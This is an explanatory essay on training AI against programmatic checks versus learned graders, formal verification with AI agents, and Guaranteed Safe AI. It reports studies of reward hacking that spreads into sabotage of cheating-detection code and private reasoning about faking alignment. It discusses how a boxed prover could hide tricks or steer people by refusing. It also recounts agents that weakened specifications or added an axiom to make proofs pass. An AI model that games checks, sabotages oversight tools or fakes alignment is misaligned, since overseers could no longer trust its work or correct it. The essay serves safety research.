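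The model's behaviour also got worse on tasks where it had never received a reward for misbehaving. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved private reasoning about pretending to be aligned.

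Ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, where it acts through tools. In this experiment, gentle training on conversations did not fully repair the damage from hard training on checks, as developers might hope it would. It also hid the remaining damage from anyone who tested only conversations.

Three measures worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The inoculated model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its other misaligned behaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. This is probably because it no longer learned to connect cheating with being the kind of system that breaks rules. Closing the gaps that allow cheating is still better,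 because an inoculated model hasn't learned to do the task.

MacDiarmid and colleagues chose environments that they knew a model could exploit, and told the model how to exploit them. Their results show that the damage can spread, but not how often it would in ordinary training. In independent work on small open models, Khalifa and colleagues found that reinforcement learning spread cheating beyond the arithmetic game where the models had learned it. This supports the idea that cheating generalizes, but not the more alarming findings about sabotage and deception.

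Using separate models would prevent some of this. One model could train hard on checks and another mildly on graders, with a program passing work between them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a partial step in this direction. DeepSeek trained separate specialists with rewards for their own domains, then replaced the earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. The final model still learns from all the specialists, so it could pick up a bad habit from any of them.

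### What developers do now

Developers of openly available models publish the most detail about their rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) calls rubric-based training a standard way to handle tasks without verifiable answers. Z.ai's *GLM-5* (2026) and Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) both combine programmatic checks with learned rewards. The table compares five reports.

| Report | Programmatic checks | Learned graders or rubrics | How they combine |
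|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Mathematics, code, logic | Helpfulness, harmlessness | Learned rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the second stage |
| *GLM-5* | Rules for whatever can be stated exactly | Writing, translation, role-play, empathy | A blend of rules and two kinds of reward model |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Code, logic, instruction following | Science answers, search, reports, general requests | Separate reward systems for verifiable and other tasks |
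| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Formal proofs, software repairs | Complex instructions, general preferences | A learned reward model throughout the main stage, then a final stage with only human-preference rewards |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Tasks with a verifier | Tasks with a reward model | Both at once, with each sample sent to its own scorer |

DeepSeek limited its use of learned rewards when training DeepSeek-R1. It used no neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training. It confined preference rewards to the final 400 steps after finding that more steps could lead to reward hacking. This is the closest match to the rule among these reports, but DeepSeek chose the limit by observing training, not by measuring the grader's error and calculating how much optimization against it was safe. The same number of steps might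 be too many for a weaker grader.

The other reports describe different defences. *GLM-5* describes blending rules with two kinds of reward model, one more susceptible to hacking and the other harder to exploit but with noisier scores. Nvidia moved away from a strict limit with Nemotron 3 Super, whose predecessor, Nemotron 3 Nano, hadn't used the learned reward model throughout its main stage. None of the reward designs in the table uses a measured error rate to set the amount of training, as Gillen proposes.

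Rubric Dropout changes the target instead of limiting the training. At each step it removes a random part of each rubric, so the model can't rely on the same criteria every time. Removing 30 to 50 percent works best. Scores from the training judge stay close to those from ordinary rubric training, and scores from a stronger judge improve. This makes the proxy harder to exploit, but developers still have to decide when to stop training.

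## How much useful work can be checked

The rule limits developers wherever they want to optimize hard but have no sound way to check the results. If most valuable work is like that, few developers will follow the rule, and those who do may fall behind the rest.

### An AI that only proves theorems

The strictest version of the rule confines a powerful AI to writing proofs. An old dialogue from AI safety discussions is about how useful such a system would be. In it, Alice and Bob want a system that stays safe even if its goals are wrong. Alice first proposes an AI that only answers questions, then suggests sealing it in a chamber on the Moon, then limiting its answers to a few bits. Bob objects each time, and argues that even a choice between two policies could steer people towards building a hostile AI later. Alice finally proposes a system that writes proofs of theorems people have chosen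 in advance. A verifier reads each proof, outputs 0 or 1, and is then destroyed with thermite.

Bob agrees that this might work, but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He speaks as a researcher at MIRI, where staff rarely know exactly which theorem they want to prove. He says that if they had always had the box, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. Alice then proposes letting the AI suggest theorems. Bob replies that an AI that can propose a framework for building other AIs, with a proof attached, has many ways to influence what people build, and could hide a trick in its proposal.

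Bob's point about choosing theorems has held up fairly well, because the choice still depends on taste. Bloom picked the conjectures for FrontierMath Erdős from 652 open problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom call the selection "a very personal and subjective judgement".

But Bob wants one achievement big enough to protect the world from other AIs, which he calls pivotal, and nearly all ordinary useful work falls short of that. The rule also allows more than Alice's box does, because it permits mild optimization where results can't be checked. An AI could suggest a few dozen theorems in its ordinary way, people could choose among them, and the AI could then search as hard as it can for proofs. If one ordinary suggestion in a million hides a trick, a random pick from the top tenth of suggestions hides one at most once in 100,000 times. This doesn't help if many of the AI's ordinary suggestions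 already hide tricks, and Bob assumes they might.

### Extracting a whole answer

A proof that something exists doesn't produce it. A commenter on one proposal for a proof-only system gave the example of nanotechnology. If the system outputs 1, engineers know that a design meeting their specification exists, but they still have to find it.

The proposal's answer relies on interactive proofs. These work for every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. People can extract a complete design by asking enough yes-or-no questions.

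Suppose engineers know that some valid design can be written in at most 1,023 bits. They ask the AI whether a valid design shorter than 512 bits exists, and keep halving the range until, after ten questions, they know the length of the shortest one. They then ask whether a valid design of that length starts with 0, and settle one more bit with each further question. After at most 1,033 questions they have the whole design. The AI can back up a "yes" by showing the verifier a design, but it needs the interactive proof to back up a "no", because it must show that no such design exists.

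Only one design comes first alphabetically among the shortest designs that pass, so the AI can't choose a passing design with a flaw that suits it. The design may still be bad, because the engineers have optimized hard for shortness, and the shortest design that passes may lack every precaution that the specification omits.

The AI can also refuse to answer. The proposal treats this as a possibly fatal problem, because a system could withhold some answers so that people ask different questions and end up following a plan it prefers. One remedy is for the engineers to fix their 1,033 questions in advance and stop for good at the first refusal. The AI can then choose only whether and where they stop, which gives it 1,034 options, or about ten bits of influence. If they think up new questions after every refusal, it has far more. The time an answer takes could also carry information, so the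 verifier has to release every result on a fixed schedule.

It is unclear how useful this would be, because nobody has established how much extra computation the prover needs on top of solving the problem, and most questions that matter to people have no mathematical definition, however large PSPACE is. The proposal lists proving theorems, building software and hardware to a specification, and finding software vulnerabilities as clearly within reach, though not pivotal. It lists nanotechnology as uncertain, because somebody would first have to write the specification.

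### Which work has a check

A more optimistic reply is that AI improves fastest at checkable tasks anyway. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei argues that the easier a task's results are to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked. He expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that has all five. If he is right, developers who follow the rule give up less than it seems, because it restricts them mainly on tasks where hard training works badly.

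His evidence is weaker than the word "law" suggests. He notes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But benchmarks become popular partly because they are easy to grade, so these successes are weak evidence about other work. Problems with a good check can also remain hard, as did the 66 conjectures left unsolved in GPT-6 Astra's benchmark run.

Wei's idea of verification is also much looser than soundness. He says, for example, that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works, but a layperson wouldn't notice if the site leaked passwords. A fast learned grader that is usually right would have most of his five properties, and training against it would quickly teach a model whatever the grader rewards, including wrong results it mistakenly accepts. In such cases his law is a reason to follow the rule.

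Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei points out that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that testing a diet of only bison and broccoli would take years. Writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests beforehand can sometimes make checking easier. The table shows roughly how much can be checked today.

| Kind of work | What a check can settle | What is left to judgment |
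|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Whether a proof establishes a formal statement | Which statements are worth proving |
| Software with stated properties | Whether the program has them for every input | Whether the list of properties is complete |
| Speeding up existing code | Whether the new version behaves like the old one | Whether the old behaviour was right |
| Chip design | Whether a circuit matches its specification | Whether the manufactured chip matches the model |
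| Schedules, routes, power grids | Whether a plan meets its constraints in a model | Whether the model matches the real system |
| Policy, writing, research judgment | Isolated facts, sums and formats | Nearly everything that makes the work good |
| Open-ended action | Whether the agent kept to limits that a program can test | Whether its actions did any good |

The first row is so large because of formal proof. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems involve no object that a short program could test. With Lean, a problem qualifies if someone can state it using Lean's mathematical library and perhaps a few short definitions. Problems in fields whose basic objects are missing from the library don't yet qualify.

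Even in mathematics, people value much that a kernel can't check. Adamczewski and Bloom describe another project, First Proof, which gave AI systems ten research problems that their contributors had solved without publishing the solutions. Thirty expert referees read 39 submissions written in ordinary prose. They considered novelty, clarity and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions. Seven of the ten problems got at least one passing grade. Refereeing covers more than a kernel can, but the grades are subjective, and the referees have to start again for every new system.

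Proof checking increasingly covers software that companies use. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes Lean proofs for new algorithms in the cryptographic library behind Windows and Azure, with specifications derived from published standards. Optimizing a program that already works takes even less specification, because the original program serves as the specification. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents search for a faster program and a proof that it is equivalent to the original. STOKE divided the work the same way, but the agents can also remove intermediate data structures or reorder whole computations.

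Chip design may be following. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports that he and a small group of AI agents under his direction took five weeks to get from application code, through a verified compiler, to a processor design that he sent for manufacture. He says that no human wrote any of the circuit description or reviewed any of the proofs. This is his own account of the project, and sending a design for manufacture does not show that the chip works.

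### What a proof costs now

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most projects. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about three person-years, and the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20. The table compares them with AI-assisted work from 2026.

| Project | What people proved correct | Size in lines | Reported effort |
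|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2005 | A C compiler | 42,000 | About 3 person-years |
| seL4, 2009 | An operating-system kernel | 200,000 | About 20 person-years |
| CertiCoq, 2026 | One step of a compiler | 7,800 | About 96 hours |
| Textbook algorithms, 2026 | About 50 algorithms and data structures | Over 100,000, including code | A few weeks |
| xv6, 2026 | An operating-system kernel and several programs | 1.6 million | 102 days |

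The CertiCoq figures come from Paraskevopoulou's *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026). She gave Claude Code an existing proof of a closely related compiler step, which had taken experts several months, and told it to adapt the technique. She guided it but wrote none of the new proof herself. Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes the textbook project, in which the supervising researcher gave instructions only in ordinary language.

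The most ambitious of these projects is Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of xv6, a small teaching kernel, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). They proved properties of the machine code running on a detailed model of a processor, with several cores, interrupts and power failures. Their main theorem covers whole sessions. For instance, if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few listed errors. They also found and fixed 11 bugs. The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented servers.

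seL4 is a fair comparison, with about 8,700 lines of C against 6,657 lines of C and assembly in xv6. The two researchers spent less than one person-year on xv6, even if both worked all 102 days, against 20 person-years for seL4. Proof length is a poor measure of difficulty, since an agent later ported the xv6 proof to Lean at about half the length. The xv6 theorem doesn't show that the system will ever respond or that one process can't leak data to another, and users care about both.

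Keeping a proof up to date now takes less work too. Recompiling the kernel moves addresses throughout the machine code and breaks many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proofs for new versions of the kernel 26 times, and a typical update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts.

Progress has been fast but uneven. In 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that formalizing an old paper with Claude Code seemed to take longer than doing it by hand. The agent occasionally wrote a conceptual mistake into the comments and later relied on it. In 2026, Zhang et al.'s *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* still reported a success rate of only about 52 percent for a language model proving theorems from the seL4 project.

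### What people still have to supply

Agents save the most work when someone has already settled what to prove. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes an agent that re-proved a library without hints, under specifications it couldn't change. Its proofs took about 28,000 lines, compared with 33,500 for the human version. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), one expert directed agents that translated a verified compiler from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The theorems and the overall structure of the proof already existed, and only three of the expert's 1,071 interactions with the agents gave technical direction.

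Without such a model, people do much more. Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words. Most were short, but the long ones told the agents which concepts to use. When the agents first worked on the file system, they stated everything in terms of raw disk contents, and the specifications became too long and fragile to finish. The researchers made the agents define files and directories first. Several times an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof, usually because the researchers hadn't yet understood the problem well enough to state it. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) reports on verifying a garbage collector, a program that frees unused memory. It likewise names the central problem as choosing a new invariant, a property that stays true at every step.

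Agents also weakened what they were supposed to prove. Early in the xv6 project, each function's specification and proof shared a file, and agents would change the specification to make the proof easier. Separating the two made it clear which files agents should leave alone. In another case, an agent couldn't prove a function correct because the function had a bug. The agent missed the bug and instead changed the kernel's code and added an axiom.

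One mistake got further. At one stage, the theorem that files survive a crash was empty because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but the researchers hadn't read all of it and learned of the problem only when they asked whether any work was unfinished.

Searching hard for a proof also favours programs that are easy to prove correct. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software projects, lets agents either prove a given program correct or write their own. In five cases where agents replaced the given algorithm with a simpler one, they proved all 250 required properties, compared with 201 using the original algorithms. A simpler algorithm may well be slower, and the check will accept it unless the specification limits running time.

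*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports on security software that AI agents wrote and verified, with 49,280 proof obligations. Some defects survived because nobody had specified the relevant property. One encoder, for example, was correct for only one of its parameter settings. Writing out the missing properties takes expertise, and people with this expertise may become harder to find. MIT Sloan reports researchers' concern that AI is taking over the entry-level work through which people learn to check work.

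### Trusting the model of the machine

The statement of the xv6 theorem about user sessions depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions that people need to read and believe, plus 21,000 lines describing the processor. That is far fewer than 1.6 million lines, but a proof checker's kernel can't check whether the processor description matches a real machine.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their model instead by running 77 small programs on an emulator and two RISC-V processors and comparing the results with what the model allowed. They found 35 discrepancies. The model's disk carried out requests in the order they arrived, but the emulator's could reorder them. The model's memory also behaved more predictably than the emulator's, so a proof about the model could have missed errors that occur only when processor cores see changes to memory in different orders. They corrected both parts of the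 model and revised the proofs. They had also found a bug in the official processor model when they couldn't complete one of their proofs.

They write that such tests don't consider every case. Processors are also unusually well suited to testing, because a processor has a written specification and anyone can run a program on it thousands of times. Neither is true of hospitals, economies or human bodies.

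### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about the outside world anyway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches that share three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification within the model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI was built, so people could in principle use a system whose inner workings they don't understand.

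An AI must be able to satisfy the specification completely, because this relieves optimization pressure, as Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote. An AI that has met a bounded specification gains nothing by going further, just as a search with a pass mark can stop at the first result that passes.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A proof that a routine sorts every list comes close to this.

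The chief objection is that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

They first say that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a plan of 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9 percent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 percent if ε is one in 1,000. Somebody has to establish ε by means other than proof.

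Strong optimization makes this harder. Suppose the world model is wrong about one ordinary plan in 10,000, and one plan in 1,000 passes the verifier. If a system searches until a plan passes, the model could be wrong about the returned plan up to 10 percent of the time. Even if the check on the plan is sound, the world model is still a proxy, and a search may find the model's errors.

Their second reply is that an AI dangerous enough to take over must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate world models must be possible. This shows at most that the AI has such a model, and people would still need one they could read and audit. The AI also only needs to predict the consequences of its own plan, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong.

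Finally, they argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most convincing of the three arguments. Engineers can test a written assumption, as the xv6 researchers did, and stop relying on it if it fails. But the argument supports a weaker claim than "guaranteed" suggests, because the proof applies to the real world only if the assumptions are true, and nobody has proved them.

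Modelling people is especially difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest instead specifying a set of things people might do and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. The set is hard to choose. If it included everything a pedestrian could do, a self-driving car could never pass one on a narrow street, but a set small enough to let the car pass would leave out the person who runs into the road.

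Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from physical laws. Specifications for everyday tasks are also hard to write. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, developers would need to define harm and model what each user might do with the advice.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas, a programme called Safeguarded AI, has moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched the programme, and Dalrymple directed it. According to Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan in early 2024 was to demonstrate AI working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, in the hope of building agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

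In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI systems. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have most of the abilities he needed. As a first demonstration, he proposed a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

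Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that ARIA moved £18 million from the cancelled work to tools for modelling and verification. She also writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. An earlier American defence programme provides evidence that verification can work outside the laboratory. Verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter.

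Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, people will mostly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore builds tools that help people write and audit these, for example by finding hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For scientific models of climate or epidemics, she suggests that checks may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness.

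The programme is due to end in late 2027. One of its open questions, according to Ammann, is how quickly these methods can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering and decision-making.
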